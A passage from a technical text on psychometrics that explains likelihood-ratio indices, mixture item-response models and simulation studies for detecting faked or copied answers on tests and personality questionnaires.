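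Both probabilities must be single numbers, but the probability of a pattern depends on the trait level, which is unknown. Levine and Drasgow therefore average over the distribution f(θ) of trait levels in the population:

P_honest(u) = ∫ P(u | θ) f(θ) dθ

They calculate P_aberrant(u) in the same way from the aberrant model.

The index can distinguish response patterns that lz cannot. In a simple example, a test has eight items of difficulty 0, four of them fakeable, and everyone is at θ = 0. Honest people then produce each of the 256 patterns equally often. Fakers answer the four fakeable items as a person at θ = 2 would, passing each with probability 0.88. A respondent who passes exactly those four has a likelihood ratio for faking of (0.88/0.5)⁴, or about 9.6. One who passes only the other four has a ratio of about 0.003. The two have the same score and the same lz, but the first respondent's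 likelihood ratio is about 3,000 times as large.

Levine and Drasgow calculate the index's hit rate at every false-positive rate. The resulting curve, which they call the performance envelope, is an upper limit for all possible methods. If the envelope is low, no method can detect that form of aberrance well from those answers. If it lies only slightly above the curve for lz, there is little point in inventing new statistics.

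Calculating P_aberrant(u) was the practical obstacle. An examinee who copies 9 answers out of 85 could have copied any of more than 400 billion sets of items, and a direct calculation adds up the probabilities for all of them. Levine and Drasgow instead processed the items one at a time, keeping a running total for each number of copied answers from 0 to 9. This takes fewer than 850 multiplications at each trait level. They published the general theory in *Optimal appropriateness measurement* (1988).

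Ordinary statistics fall further below the limit for some kinds of aberrance than for others. In *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores*, Drasgow and Levine (1986) found that one version of lz detected about 65% as many spuriously high scores as the optimal index did at low false-positive rates. Copying is one source of such scores. For spuriously low scores, both versions they tried were far from optimal.

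In *Evaluation of Optimal Appropriateness Measurement for Use in Practical Settings*, Drasgow, Levine and colleagues (1990) simulated cheating on a 50-item verbal test and a 54-item quantitative test. They changed 5, 10 or 15 answers per test to correct ones and kept the simulated cheaters whose scores ended up just above average. At a 5% false-positive rate, the likelihood-ratio index detected 16%, 35% and 62% of them, compared with 12%, 24% and 44% for lz. Even though the index used the correct model of cheating, it missed about five in six cheaters with 5 changed answers per test because, the researchers explain, a few copied answers look just like a few lucky guesses.

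### Depending on a model of the cheat

The limit applies only to the model of aberrance the analyst specified. In practice, the analyst has to guess how many answers a cheater copied or how much a faker exaggerated, and the index is no longer optimal if the guess is wrong.

Some wrong assumptions lower the hit rate only slightly. When Drasgow and colleagues assumed 10 copied answers per test but the true number was 15, the hit rate fell from 48% to 44%. Assuming the wrong distribution of trait levels made almost no difference on tests of this length. Errors in the model of honest responding had a larger effect, and treating the verbal and quantitative items as one long test of a single ability lowered the hit rate for copying from 32% to 20%. *The Lack of Robustness of a Statistic Based on the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* draws a more pessimistic conclusion about a special case of the index designed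 to detect advance knowledge of a known set of items.

The limit also depends on how much information the analyst keeps from each answer. In the 1990 simulations, with 10 items per test answered at random, the index detected 85% of cases when it used the specific wrong option chosen, but 66% when it used only whether each answer was right or wrong. Levine and Drasgow describe an experiment in which people failed a test on purpose. These people often picked obviously incorrect options, which was rare among people who really failed. They also produced the answer sequence ADADAD fairly often, while real failures almost never did. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would have discarded this evidence. A likelihood ratio built from models of such sequences was clearly more powerful than every available alternative.

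### Uniform faking leaves no misfit

Suppose that a respondent's trait level is θ, but he answers every item as an honest person at θ + δ would. By local independence, his probability of producing the pattern u is the product of the item probabilities at θ + δ, just as it is for that honest person:

P(u | faker at θ) = P(u | honest person at θ + δ)

The faker and an honest person at θ + δ are equally likely to produce any given response pattern. A detection rule flags certain patterns, so the chance that it flags a person is the sum of that person's probabilities of producing those patterns. This sum is the same for both people, so the rule flags this kind of faker exactly as often as it flags honest people at θ + δ.

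The proof does not depend on the Rasch model, the length of the test or the choice of statistic, so it covers Guttman errors, lz* and the likelihood-ratio index. If a rule has a false-positive rate of 5% at every trait level, its hit rate for uniform faking is also 5%. The same holds for a negative δ, so a person can feign a lower ability without misfit by failing each item as often as a weaker person would.

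Despite this result, the likelihood-ratio index can detect some fakers because it also uses the distribution of trait levels, but it does so by flagging high scorers. If fakers all move upwards, high scores become more common among them, and the index rises with the apparent trait level. Suppose that trait levels follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, that fakers move up by half a standard deviation, and that the test measures perfectly. Flagging everyone above the level that only the top 5% of honest people exceed then catches about 13% of fakers, but it also accuses every honest person in that top 5%. An employer who wants to hire the most conscientious applicants would do better with no rule.

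Distinguishing a faker from an honest person at the same apparent level requires evidence beyond their original answers, such as a retest under honest instructions or a record that contradicts a claim. Sinharay similarly recommends combining person-fit statistics with seating charts, video or interviews in cases of suspected test fraud.

Uniform faking is hard, however. The respondent must know roughly how often a person at the target level would endorse each statement, including those whose desirable answer is unclear, and must be willing to lie on statements that someone could check. The people who answered ADADAD were clearly not imitating weak examinees in this way. The proof shows that a perfect imitation is undetectable, but how close real fakers come to one is an empirical question.

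### Partial faking

Shifting only some answers leaves evidence in the response pattern. Zickar and Drasgow used a likelihood-ratio index based on a model in which a faker answers fakeable items as if their trait level were 0.5 higher and answers the rest honestly.

A rough approximation, which is not a published result, shows how strong the trace is. Divide the test into fakeable items with information I₁ and unfakeable items with information I₂, and estimate the trait level separately from each part. For an honest person the two estimates differ only by chance. For a faker who shifts by δ on the fakeable items, the first estimate is higher by δ on average. The difference between the estimates has a variance of about 1/I₁ + 1/I₂, so its average size in standard deviations is

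signal = δ √(I₁I₂ / (I₁ + I₂))

A one-sided test at the 5% level flags a difference of more than 1.645 standard deviations. Its power is therefore Φ(signal − 1.645), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

If I₁ = I₂ = 2 and δ = 1 logit, the signal is 1 and the power is about 26%. Each half would need about 12 items like those on the eight-item test to provide this much information about a person near the middle of the scale. Quadrupling the number of items would raise the signal to 2 and the power to about 64%, as would doubling the shift to 2 logits.

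The mix of items matters as well. The table gives the power for a shift of 1 logit.

| Share of information in fakeable items | Total information 4 | Total information 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 15% | 33% |
| 25% or 75% | 22% | 53% |
| 50% | 26% | 64% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

Detection works best when half the items are fakeable. With few fakeable items there is little faking to observe, and with few unfakeable ones there is no reliable standard to compare it with. The bottom row shows uniform faking, where the detection rate is no higher than the false-positive rate. Zickar and Drasgow argued for a similar balance on practical grounds, and in their Army data the two scales with the smallest share of fakeable items had consistently low hit rates. They also found that assuming a shift of 0.25 or 1.0 instead of 0.5 hardly changed their results. This may be because, under the approximation,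 the best rule is to flag large differences between the two estimates, whatever the size of the shift.

A test with 26% power is of limited use in hiring. If 300 of 1,000 applicants fake in this way, the test flags 78 of them along with 35 honest people. About 69% of the flags are correct, but the test misses 222 fakers, so not being flagged is very weak evidence of honesty.

These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the analyst knows which items are fakeable and that every faker shifts by the same amount on all of them. An analyst who doesn't know this has to use a general statistic such as lz, which responds to faking only if the fakeable items differ in difficulty from the others. On the eight-item test, comparing the two halves would detect a shift of 1 logit on four items about 14% of the time. By the same kind of approximation, lz would detect it about 13% of the time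 if the four hardest items were fakeable. If the fakeable items were spread evenly over easy and hard ones, lz would flag about 5% of fakers, the same rate as for honest people. If the four easiest items were fakeable, lz would flag only about 2% of fakers, because passing more of the easy items makes a response pattern look more orderly.

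## How mixture models separate honest from distorting respondents

The likelihood-ratio index works only if the analyst has a model of faking before looking at the data. Mixture models make the same comparison between a model of honest answering and a model of aberrant answering, but they estimate much of both from the answers, along with the share of people in each class.

### The mixture equation

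Let π_c be the share of people in class c, and P(u | c) the probability that a member of that class produces the answer pattern u. The probability that a randomly chosen person produces it is then

P(u) = Σ π_c P(u | c)

where the sum runs over the classes. As in the likelihood-ratio index, P(u | c) is an average over the trait levels in the class:

P(u | c) = ∫ P(u | θ, c) f_c(θ) dθ

Bayes' rule turns these quantities into a membership probability, the probability that someone who produced pattern u belongs to class c:

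P(c | u) = π_c P(u | c) / P(u)

With two classes, odds are easier to use. The odds that a person is faking equal the odds before seeing the answers multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If 30% of applicants fake and a pattern is 4 times as probable among fakers as among honest people, the odds that a person with that pattern is faking are (0.3/0.7) × 4 = 1.71. The probability is 1.71/2.71, or about 63%.

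Counting people gives the same result. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applicants are fakers, and that 80% of fakers and 20% of honest people show a certain pattern. Then 240 fakers and 140 honest people show it, so an applicant with the pattern has a 63% probability (240/380) of belonging to the faking group. Of the 620 applicants without the pattern, 60 are fakers, so their probability of belonging to that group is about 10%.

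The class share is the base rate. If only 5% of applicants fake, the same pattern gives a 17% probability of belonging to the faking class. An honest applicant's estimated probability of faking therefore depends partly on how many other applicants fake.

Analysts usually assign each person to the most probable class. In the example, this labels all 380 people with the pattern as fakers, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. An employer who wants to accuse fewer honest people can require a membership probability above 50%, but a threshold of 70% would flag nobody in this example.

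### Rost's mixed Rasch model

An *exploratory* mixture leaves the meaning of the classes open. The best-known one comes from Jürgen Rost, in *Rasch Models in Latent Classes* (1990). The Rasch model holds within each class, but the item difficulties may differ between classes:

P(pass item i | θ, c) = exp(θ − b_ic) / (1 + exp(θ − b_ic))

Suppose a conscientiousness scale includes the statements "I usually keep appointments" and "I have never been late". In one class their locations are −1 and 1, so the second is much harder to endorse. In the other class both are at 0. If a person in the first class endorses exactly one of the two, the probability that it is the second statement is e^−1 / (e^1 + e^−1), or 12%, whatever the person's trait level. In the second class it is 50%. Among people who endorse exactly one statement, endorsing "I have never been late" is therefore about 4.2 times as probable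 in the second class.

The trait level drops out of this calculation because the total score contains all the information the answers give about it. Rost's estimation method, conditional maximum likelihood, uses this property to estimate each class's item difficulties. The analyst doesn't have to specify the item order or class sizes beforehand.

The analyst names the classes after fitting the model. If flattering statements are unusually easy to endorse in one class, the analyst may call it "faking". Seitz and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which Michael Zickar and others fitted a rating-scale version of the mixture model to job applicants' answers. Zickar's team found three classes, which they interpreted as honest, slight faking and extreme faking. The classes differed in the order and spacing of their thresholds, the trait levels at which people move from one response option to the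 next.

Seitz and colleagues object that such classes may reflect something other than faking. Many exploratory analyses of rating scales have found two classes with different threshold spacing, and researchers usually attribute the difference to a preference for extreme options. A person with closely spaced thresholds moves from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" over a narrow range of the trait, and may be honest.

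Brown and Böckenholt (2022), in *Intermittent Faking of Personality Profiles in High-Stakes Assessments*, doubt the "slight faking" class in particular, because they think people who want a job are unlikely to aim for a half-good profile. Someone who fakes some answers fully and gives others honestly could end up in this class, since the model requires the same behaviour throughout the test. Their argument isn't conclusive. They also note that many test takers avoid extreme answers that might seem unbelievable or arrogant, which is a good reason to exaggerate only a little.

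The classes may not be distinct groups. *A Relation between a Between-item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch* shows that a model with several traits, each measured by its own items, is formally equivalent to a continuous mixture of Rasch models. If half the items measure diligence and half sociability, people who are one logit more diligent than sociable look like a class for whom every diligence item is one logit easier. People with a different gap between the two traits look like another class. A two-class mixture would then split a continuum in two, and its good fit would not be evidence of two kinds of people.

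### Estimation and the number of classes

Estimating a mixture is circular because membership probabilities depend on the class shares and item parameters, but estimating those requires some idea of who belongs to which class. Rost uses the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the membership probabilities and estimating the shares and parameters.

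In the example with 1,000 applicants, an analyst who knows the rates of 80% and 20% but not the share of fakers could start by guessing 50%. This guess gives membership probabilities of 80% for the 380 people with the pattern and 20% for the rest. The average across everyone is 43%, which becomes the next guess. Further rounds give 38%, then 35%, and the estimate eventually settles at 30%. In a full analysis, each round also re-estimates the item parameters, weighting each person in each class by their probability of belonging to it.

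A single pattern would not be enough to estimate those parameters. If the analyst didn't know the rate among fakers, a rate of 50% and a faking share of 60% would explain the 380 people equally well. Having many items helps because when fakers endorse several flattering statements together, mixing them with honest people makes those endorsements correlate more strongly than one honest class would predict.

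The EM algorithm never makes the fit worse at any step, but it can stop at a solution that fits better than similar ones without being the best overall. Analysts therefore run it from many starting points. Seitz and colleagues instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a Bayesian method that repeatedly draws parameter values and a class for each person. The share of draws that put a person in a class estimates the probability that the person belongs to it. In their simulation, fitting the model to one data set took more than ten hours on a high-performance computer.

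More classes generally fit the data better, so analysts choose their number with an information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Two common ones are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k and BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

where L is the likelihood, k the number of parameters and N the number of people. The analyst picks the model with the lowest value. If another class adds 30 parameters in a sample of 1,000, it has to raise ln L by more than 30 to lower the AIC, but by more than 104 to lower the BIC. The two can disagree, and neither tests whether an added class has anything to do with faking. The class may instead be compensating for another error in the model, such as treating items with different discriminations as equal.

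Seitz and colleagues use Bayesian criteria that work on a similar principle, but they also advise looking at class sizes. If the model assigns almost no respondents to a class, the analyst can leave that class out.

To summarise how clearly the model separates people, they calculate an entropy index:

entropy = 1 − ΣΣ(−p ln p) / (N ln C)

Here p is a person's membership probability for a class, the sums run over people and classes, and C is the number of classes. The index is 1 if every membership is certain and 0 if each person's probabilities are equal across classes. In the running example it is only 0.35. A high value means that the model assigns people to classes with little uncertainty, but those assignments can still be wrong.

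Exploratory mixtures are subject to *label switching*. Nothing in the equation distinguishes class 1 from class 2, so swapping their labels leaves the likelihood unchanged. With the EM algorithm, this mostly makes runs harder to compare. In a Bayesian analysis, the labels can swap partway through sampling. If an item has a difficulty of −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and the labels swap halfway, its average difficulty comes out near 0 in both classes. A model that gives each class a different structure from the start avoids this problem.

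### The HYBRID model

A *confirmatory* mixture fixes in advance what each class means. Yamamoto (1987) developed an early version, called HYBRID, in *A Model That Combines IRT and Latent Class Models*. In *Hybrid Model of IRT and Latent Class Models*, Yamamoto (1989) explains his concern that item response theory cannot represent whether an answer came from a rule or a particular misunderstanding.

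Seitz and colleagues describe a form of the HYBRID model with two classes. Respondents in one class answer according to an ordinary item response model, while those in the other answer at random, so their answers are independent of the trait and of each other.

If the eight items on Anna, Ben and Carla's test are true-or-false questions, a person who guesses throughout produces any given response pattern with probability 1/256. If we simplify by placing every honest person at θ = 0, Carla's pattern is about 15 times as probable under guessing as under honest answering, Ben's about 0.27 times and Anna's about 0.04 times. If 10% of examinees guess, the probability of belonging to the random class is then 62% for Carla, 3% for Ben and 0.4% for Anna.

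This is more specific than Carla's low lz, but the conclusion can be wrong if the model leaves out the relevant class. If she had copied two answers, a model with only "ability" and "random" classes might still put her in the random class.

*Modeling the Mixture of IRT and Pattern Responses* (Everson and Yamamoto, 1995) presents a later version that locates the point in the test where answers stop reflecting ability and start to look random. Everson and Yamamoto used it to detect speededness, the effect of a time limit on performance. Such a model could represent the examinee who began filling in the same option around item 31, whereas a class for random answering throughout the test would fit him poorly.

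### Classes for honest and faked answers

HYBRID's random class describes faking poorly, because fakers read the statements and choose answers that look good. Many earlier models of faking have no classes. They treat everyone's answers as influenced by both the trait and a continuous faking dimension, so they adjust honest people's trait scores for faking that never happened.

Seitz and colleagues based their classes on a think-aloud study in which Chet Robie and others observed people answering a personality test as if they were applying for a job. Some participants considered only themselves, some considered only the ideal applicant, and some considered both. The model has a traits-only class, a faking-only class, and a class that combines the two.

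For an item that measures one trait, the probability of choosing option k is proportional to

exp(a_i k θ + f_i d_ik η + g_ikc)

and dividing by the sum of this expression over all options gives the probability itself. Here θ is the person's trait level and η a faking score, the degree to which they follow desirability. The slopes a_i and f_i determine how strongly each influences the answer. The intercept g_ikc makes an option more or less popular in class c.

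The desirability of each option, d_ik, comes from a separate pilot study in which participants imagined applying for the job and rated every response option of every item. The researchers rescaled the mean ratings to run from 0 to 6. Because each option has its own rating, the model can represent items where the most desirable answer lies in the middle, as it might for a statement about taking charge when the job is a supporting one.

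The table shows that two slopes are fixed at zero. It also gives the answer probabilities for an invented item with the options "disagree" (desirability 0), "partly agree" (desirability 2) and "agree" (desirability 1). The respondent has θ = 1 and η = 1, the other slopes are 1, and the intercepts are 0.

| Class | Trait slope | Faking slope | Disagree | Partly agree | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
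| Traits only | Estimated | 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Traits and faking | Estimated | Estimated | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Faking only | 0 | Estimated | 9% | 67% | 24% |

In the traits-only class, the faking slope is zero, so faking has no influence on anybody's answers. A faking score of zero in the traits-and-faking class instead means an average degree of faking. The term with η is then zero, and only the class-specific intercepts distinguish the person's answers from those of an honest person with the same trait level.

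The nonzero slopes are the same in every class so that θ and η keep their meaning. The intercepts can differ because the classes use the response options differently. Letting the intercepts differ helps separate the classes, but it makes trait scores harder to compare between them. If one class endorses more of the conscientious statements, its members may be more conscientious or may find those statements easier to endorse.

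Seitz and colleagues suggest two ways to put the scores on a common scale. One is to include anchor items, neutral statements that work identically in all classes. The other is to assume that the true traits have the same distribution in every class. They made this assumption because their questionnaires had no anchor items, but they advise caution in comparing applicants from different classes, since it may be false.

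The model can also use information from outside the questionnaire, such as an integrity or intelligence test, to predict class membership. Each person then has a separate starting probability, which replaces the single class share. With a likelihood ratio of 4, an applicant who starts at 20% ends at 50%, while one who starts at 40% ends at 73%. This may improve accuracy on average, but two applicants with identical answers can be classified differently because of their intelligence scores, and an employer would have to decide whether that is fair.

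### Switching between honest and faked answers

In the models described so far, each person belongs to one class for the whole test. Brown and Böckenholt think this is often unrealistic. An applicant who is already punctual has no reason to lie about punctuality, and research on cheating has found that most people cheat only a little so that they can still think of themselves as honourable.

In their model, each answer comes from either a "real" or an "ideal" profile. Real answers depend on the person's traits. Ideal answers depend on a single factor, which describes how extreme a profile the person thinks would impress the employer. Each kind has its own average answers and amount of variation. The probability that a person edits answer i, replacing the real answer with an ideal one, is

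P(edit) = exp(t_i + e) / (1 + exp(t_i + e))

where e is the person's overall tendency to edit and t_i the item's tendency to attract editing. A person with e = 0 edits an item with t_i = 0 half the time. If the item concerns an important job requirement and t_i is 1, the probability rises to 73%. Brown and Böckenholt can test this by letting t_i depend on independent ratings of how important each attribute is to the job.

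Given a person's traits and tendencies, each answer is a separate mixture of two possibilities, edited or unedited, so for 10 items the program multiplies 10 two-part sums instead of going through all 1,024 combinations. It then averages the result over the possible trait levels and tendencies. If people differ enormously in e, the tendency to edit, almost everyone edits either everything or nothing, and the model becomes an ordinary two-class mixture.

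A fixed-class model, which treats each person as either honest or faking throughout, gives misleading classifications of people who fake only some items. Brown and Böckenholt found in simulated data that the model classified these people mainly by their answers to the items on which real and ideal answers differ most. Someone who faked one such item could look like a complete faker, while someone who faked several less revealing items could look honest.

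Their model has no class for an answer that reflects both the trait and desirability. Seitz and Ulitzsch add one by letting the three classes of the Seitz model vary from item to item. A person's strategy inclination, ψ, determines how likely each class is:

P(class c on item i) ∝ exp(νcψ + β_ic)

Here c is 0 for traits only, 1 for traits and faking, and 2 for faking only. The slope ν is positive, so a higher ψ moves a person from honest answering towards pure faking. The intercepts β_ic let the amount of faking vary by item.

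A single answer gives little evidence of its class, so the model also uses how long the person took to answer. Each class has its own distribution of response times, after allowing for the person's general speed. Seitz and Ulitzsch expect answers that combine traits and faking to take longest, because the respondent recalls an honest answer and then edits it. They leave open whether pure faking is faster or slower than honest answering, because earlier results conflict.

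Response time provides a second likelihood ratio. Suppose that honest answers to an item take a median of 6 seconds and purely faked ones 4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale in both classes. An answer given in 3 seconds is then 2.2 times as probable under pure faking as under honest answering, and one given in 6 seconds is 0.7 times as probable. The model multiplies these ratios by those from the answers themselves. It uses no fixed cut-off to separate the classes, and one quick answer does not automatically make an honest person look dishonest.

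The model assumes that answers and response times are independent once the class and the person's characteristics are known. It also assumes that people work at a constant speed, which may not hold if they tire or improve with practice. Seitz and Ulitzsch recommend looking for general trends in a person's classifications and placing little trust in any single one. The model takes about twelve hours to fit, but scoring a new applicant takes only seconds if the item parameters come from an earlier sample.

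### Forced-choice blocks

In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents rank several statements according to how well each describes them. If the statements are equally desirable, a faker has no obvious best order. Frick uses a mixture to estimate how well each block of statements achieves this:

P(order r) = P(fake) P(r | fake) + (1 − P(fake)) P(r | honest)

An honest ranking depends on the person's traits. Among fakers, the probability of each order varies between blocks but is the same for everyone, which assumes that fakers share one view of what looks good. The probability of faking combines the person's faking tendency, F, with the block's fakability, α:

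P(fake) = Φ(F + α)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Frick derives α from the extent to which fakers agree. The sum of squared differences between the order probabilities and their average is Φ(α), so greater agreement means higher fakability.

A block of three statements can be ranked in six orders. If fakers choose evenly among four of them, the sum is 0.083 and α is −1.38, so a person with F = 1 has a 35% chance of faking the block. The chance rises to 72% if fakers choose evenly between two orders, and to 98% if they all choose the same one. A test developer can use such estimates to find the blocks that need better matching.

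Frick's method requires the same people's answers from both a low-stakes and a high-stakes setting, so an employer who has only application answers cannot use it. Estimating the honest and faking parts together would take too much computation, because the probability of an honest ranking involves several nested integrals. Frick therefore fits the honest model to the low-stakes answers first, calculates how likely each person is to give each ranking honestly, and treats those probabilities as known when analysing the high-stakes answers. Frick presents the model as a tool for improving questionnaires rather than for correcting applicants' scores.

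### How a mixture can represent uniform faking

Uniform faking, a shift of δ on every item, leaves no misfit. A mixture can still include uniform fakers as a class. Its members have the same traits as honest people, but every item is easier for them by δ:

b_i,faking = b_i,honest − δ

Rost's conditional method cannot detect this difference from the answer pattern at a given total score. Lowering both locations in the punctuality example by the same amount leaves the 12% unchanged. Any information about uniform faking must come from the distribution of total scores.

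If honest trait levels follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the test measures perfectly, the likelihood ratio at an apparent level t is

LR = exp(δt − δ²/2)

With 30% fakers and a shift of half a standard deviation, a person at t = 2 has a 51% probability of belonging to the faking class, and a person at t = 3 has a 63% probability. An honest person and a faker at the same apparent level receive the same probability, as the proof about uniform faking implies, so the mixture model cannot tell them apart even though it includes a faking class.

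The model also needs strong assumptions to estimate how large the faking class is. Mixing honest people with these fakers produces an almost normal distribution, with a skewness of about 0.01. By a rough calculation, it would take about 250,000 applicants for that skewness to reach two standard errors, even with perfect measurement. If the shift were two standard deviations, about 330 applicants would be enough. If honest trait levels are themselves slightly skewed, the model may treat that skewness as faking.

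Assuming that honest people and fakers have the same true traits lets researchers attribute a difference in their average answers to faking. But the assumption may be wrong, because applicants who describe themselves as unusually conscientious may really be so. Anchor items would not help with fakers who shift all their answers by the same amount, including their answers to neutral statements.

Measuring several traits provides more evidence. If fakers raise three traits by half a standard deviation each, and the traits are uncorrelated among honest people, someone at t = 2 on all three has an 86% probability of belonging to the faking class. But honest people who are high on one desirable trait are often high on others. With correlations of 0.3 between the traits, the probability falls to 69%. If the analyst wrongly assumed that honest traits were uncorrelated, the model would overestimate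 the probability that people with several real strengths are faking.

The proof covers only the answers from one sitting, so response times or a retest under honest instructions can provide more information. Two people who give identical answers may take different amounts of time.

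## Simulation studies of power and false positives

Researchers rarely know for certain who cheated or faked in real test data, but in a simulation they create the respondents themselves. A program draws a trait level for each respondent, calculates the probability of each answer from an item response model, and draws the answers at random with those probabilities. It then changes some respondents' answers, for example by marking ten failed items as correct, and applies the detection method to everyone. Because the researchers know whose answers were changed, they can calculate the hit rate and the false-positive rate by counting.

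Simulation studies are limited because the researcher decides what aberrance looks like. Simulated cheaters usually get every copied item right, although in a real test the person they copy from would make mistakes. Simulated honest respondents usually follow the model exactly, unlike real people. A high hit rate therefore shows only that a method can detect one kind of aberrance under good conditions.

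### Comparing the statistics

In 2003, George Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics in the study where he set the HT cut-off of 0.22. According to Beck, Albano and Smith (2019) in *Person-Fit as an Index of Inattentive Responding*, he generated right-or-wrong answers from the Rasch model and combined five kinds of aberrant answering with four shares of aberrant respondents and three test lengths. He judged each statistic by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen aberrant respondent looks more aberrant than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless statistic and 1 for a perfect one.

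HT had the highest AUC overall, and U3 was best at finding people who answered at random. Guttman errors and lz were acceptable but less accurate. Detection became harder as the share of aberrant respondents grew, but the statistics' relative performance stayed essentially the same.

HT's advantage depends on test length. Dimitrov and Smith (2006), in *Adjusted Rasch person-fit statistics*, compared HT with lz and a statistic based on outfit, on simulated Rasch tests of 10, 20 and 30 items. They also adjusted the two model-based statistics by calculating the probability of each answer more exactly, which improved them slightly. HT still detected substantially more aberrant patterns than either statistic, adjusted or not, on the 20-item and 30-item tests, but not on the 10-item test, which is about the length of many personality scales.

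Karabatsos combined the simulated data sets before calculating the ROC curves, which may also have favoured HT. Sinharay (2017), in *Are the Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics More Powerful Than Their Parametric Counterparts?*, revisited the simulations. According to Beck and colleagues, he found that statistics such as HT, which need no item response model, were less effective when each data set had its own curve. A test user has only one data set, so the separate curves are more relevant.

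An invented example shows how pooling data sets can inflate the AUC. Data set A has 5 aberrant and 95 honest respondents, and data set B has 50 of each. Everyone in B has a lower HT than anyone in A, because B's many disorderly response patterns reduce the agreement between people. If HT cannot distinguish aberrant from honest respondents within either data set, its AUC is 0.5 in each, but about 0.78 in the pooled data, because most of the aberrant respondents come from B.

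In a 2014 study that Beck and colleagues cite, an index based on factor analysis detected cheating better than HT and lz under some conditions, but every index did poorly under others.

Even an optimal statistic can have limited power. On a long simulated test, one version of lz reached about 65% of the optimal hit rate for spuriously high scores, but Drasgow and Levine describe even the optimal rates as only moderately high.

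### The effects of the test and the trait level

Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, simulated a test of 121 items with difficulties spread evenly from −2.7 to 2.7. Their item model allows for guessing, so even the weakest examinee answers an average item correctly about 20% of the time. To simulate cheating, they picked 18, 24 or 36 items at random for each examinee and scored them as correct. They set the cut-off for lz so that it would flag 5% of honest examinees at every trait level if the true level were known.

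The table gives the share of examinees that lz flagged when Armstrong and colleagues estimated the trait level from the answers, as a test user must. The column for 0 items shows the false-positive rate.

| Test | Trait level | 0 items | 18 items | 24 items | 36 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −2.5 | 4% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| Standard | −1 | 4% | 56% | 75% | 95% |
| Standard | 0 | 4% | 28% | 42% | 67% |
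| Discrimination 0.5 instead of 1 | −1 | 4% | 26% | 35% | 51% |
| Discrimination 1.5 instead of 1 | −1 | 4% | 69% | 88% | 99% |
| Guessing 10% instead of 20% | −1 | 4% | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| Easy items only (−2.7 to 0) | −1 | 2% | 4% | 5% | 7% |

Weak examinees are easier to detect partly because cheating changes more of their answers. Marking 18 items as right changes about 13 answers for an examinee with an ability of −2.5 but only about 7 for one with an ability of 0, who would have passed the other 11 anyway. Each changed answer is also more surprising from a weaker examinee. Higher discrimination and less guessing help too, because they make an honest examinee less likely to pass a hard item.

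On the easy test, lz detected almost no cheating, because extra correct answers on easy items make a response pattern look more regular. In the most extreme case, examinees with a trait level of −2 took a test with item difficulties from −2.7 to −2 and had 36 items marked as correct. Even when the true trait level was known, none of them had an lz low enough to be flagged. A test that flagged unusually high lz values, which indicate overly regular patterns, would have caught 64% of them with a 5% false-positive rate among honest examinees.

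Armstrong and colleagues also simulated spuriously low scores by giving examinees a 20% chance of answering each of 18 randomly chosen items correctly, regardless of difficulty. When lz was computed with estimated trait levels, it flagged 53% of these examinees at a true trait level of 0 and 90% at a level of 1. With the true level known, the detection rate at 0 would have been 84%. Estimation lowers the rate because the failures pull the estimate down, which makes them look less surprising. Person-fit statistics are best at detecting this kind of underperformance, in which examinees miss easy and hard items alike. Someone who failed mainly the harder items would have been more difficult to detect.

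Guessing can also be hard to detect. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* describes simulations with 40 items in which some examinees guessed on part of the harder half of the test, with a 20% chance of success. Under the Rasch model, lz was worst at detecting this guessing at a trait level of −2. Honest examinees at that level pass 22% of the items on average, so guessing hardly changed their results.

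Earlier research reviewed in the same article found that the power of lz rises with the share of aberrant answers and then falls. Once aberrant answers dominate, the estimated trait level shifts toward them, and the remaining honest answers start to look aberrant.

### Inattentive answers to rating scales

Most of these simulations use items with right and wrong answers. To see whether the results hold for rating scales, Beck and colleagues used real answers from a survey given twice to American students, first to 1,368 and then to 3,831. The survey had 34 statements about mathematics, each with five response options. One extra item told students to choose option 4, and the researchers treated anyone who chose a different option as inattentive.

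HT again had the highest AUC, but it was only 0.66 in both surveys. The AUC for lz was 0.59 in the first survey and 0.61 in the second, and completion time did about as well, at 0.61 and 0.57. Normed Guttman errors (0.51 and 0.52) and U3 (0.51 in both) were barely better than chance, although U3 had been the best statistic for detecting random answers in Karabatsos's simulations.

The extra item is an imperfect measure of inattention. Someone who ticks boxes at random has a 20% chance of choosing option 4, and an otherwise attentive student may slip on a single item. Such errors would make every statistic look worse than it is, but they affect all the statistics equally, so they don't explain why U3 fell so far behind HT. Simulated rankings of person-fit statistics may therefore not carry over to real questionnaires.

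### When the item model is wrong

In most simulations, the analyst uses the same item model that generated the answers. In *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification*, Hong and colleagues (2020) generated answers from one model and analysed them with another. For some combinations of models, the overall false-positive rate was fairly accurate, but the rate was greatly inflated at particular trait levels, most often extreme ones.

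An overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate at the extremes of the scale because most people are near the middle. If 90% of honest people are in the middle and a statistic flags 3% of them, but it flags 23% of the 10% at the extremes, its overall false-positive rate is 5%. An employer who hires from the top of the scale would mostly be considering people for whom the rate is 23%.

Ignoring guessing can easily produce false positives. Under the Rasch model, a person four logits below an item's difficulty has a 2% chance of answering it correctly. If the item has five options and the person can guess, the chance is about 21%. On ten such items, the chance of at least one correct answer is 91%, compared with 17% under the Rasch model. Very weak examinees who guess honestly on items they can't solve will look as if they had copied.

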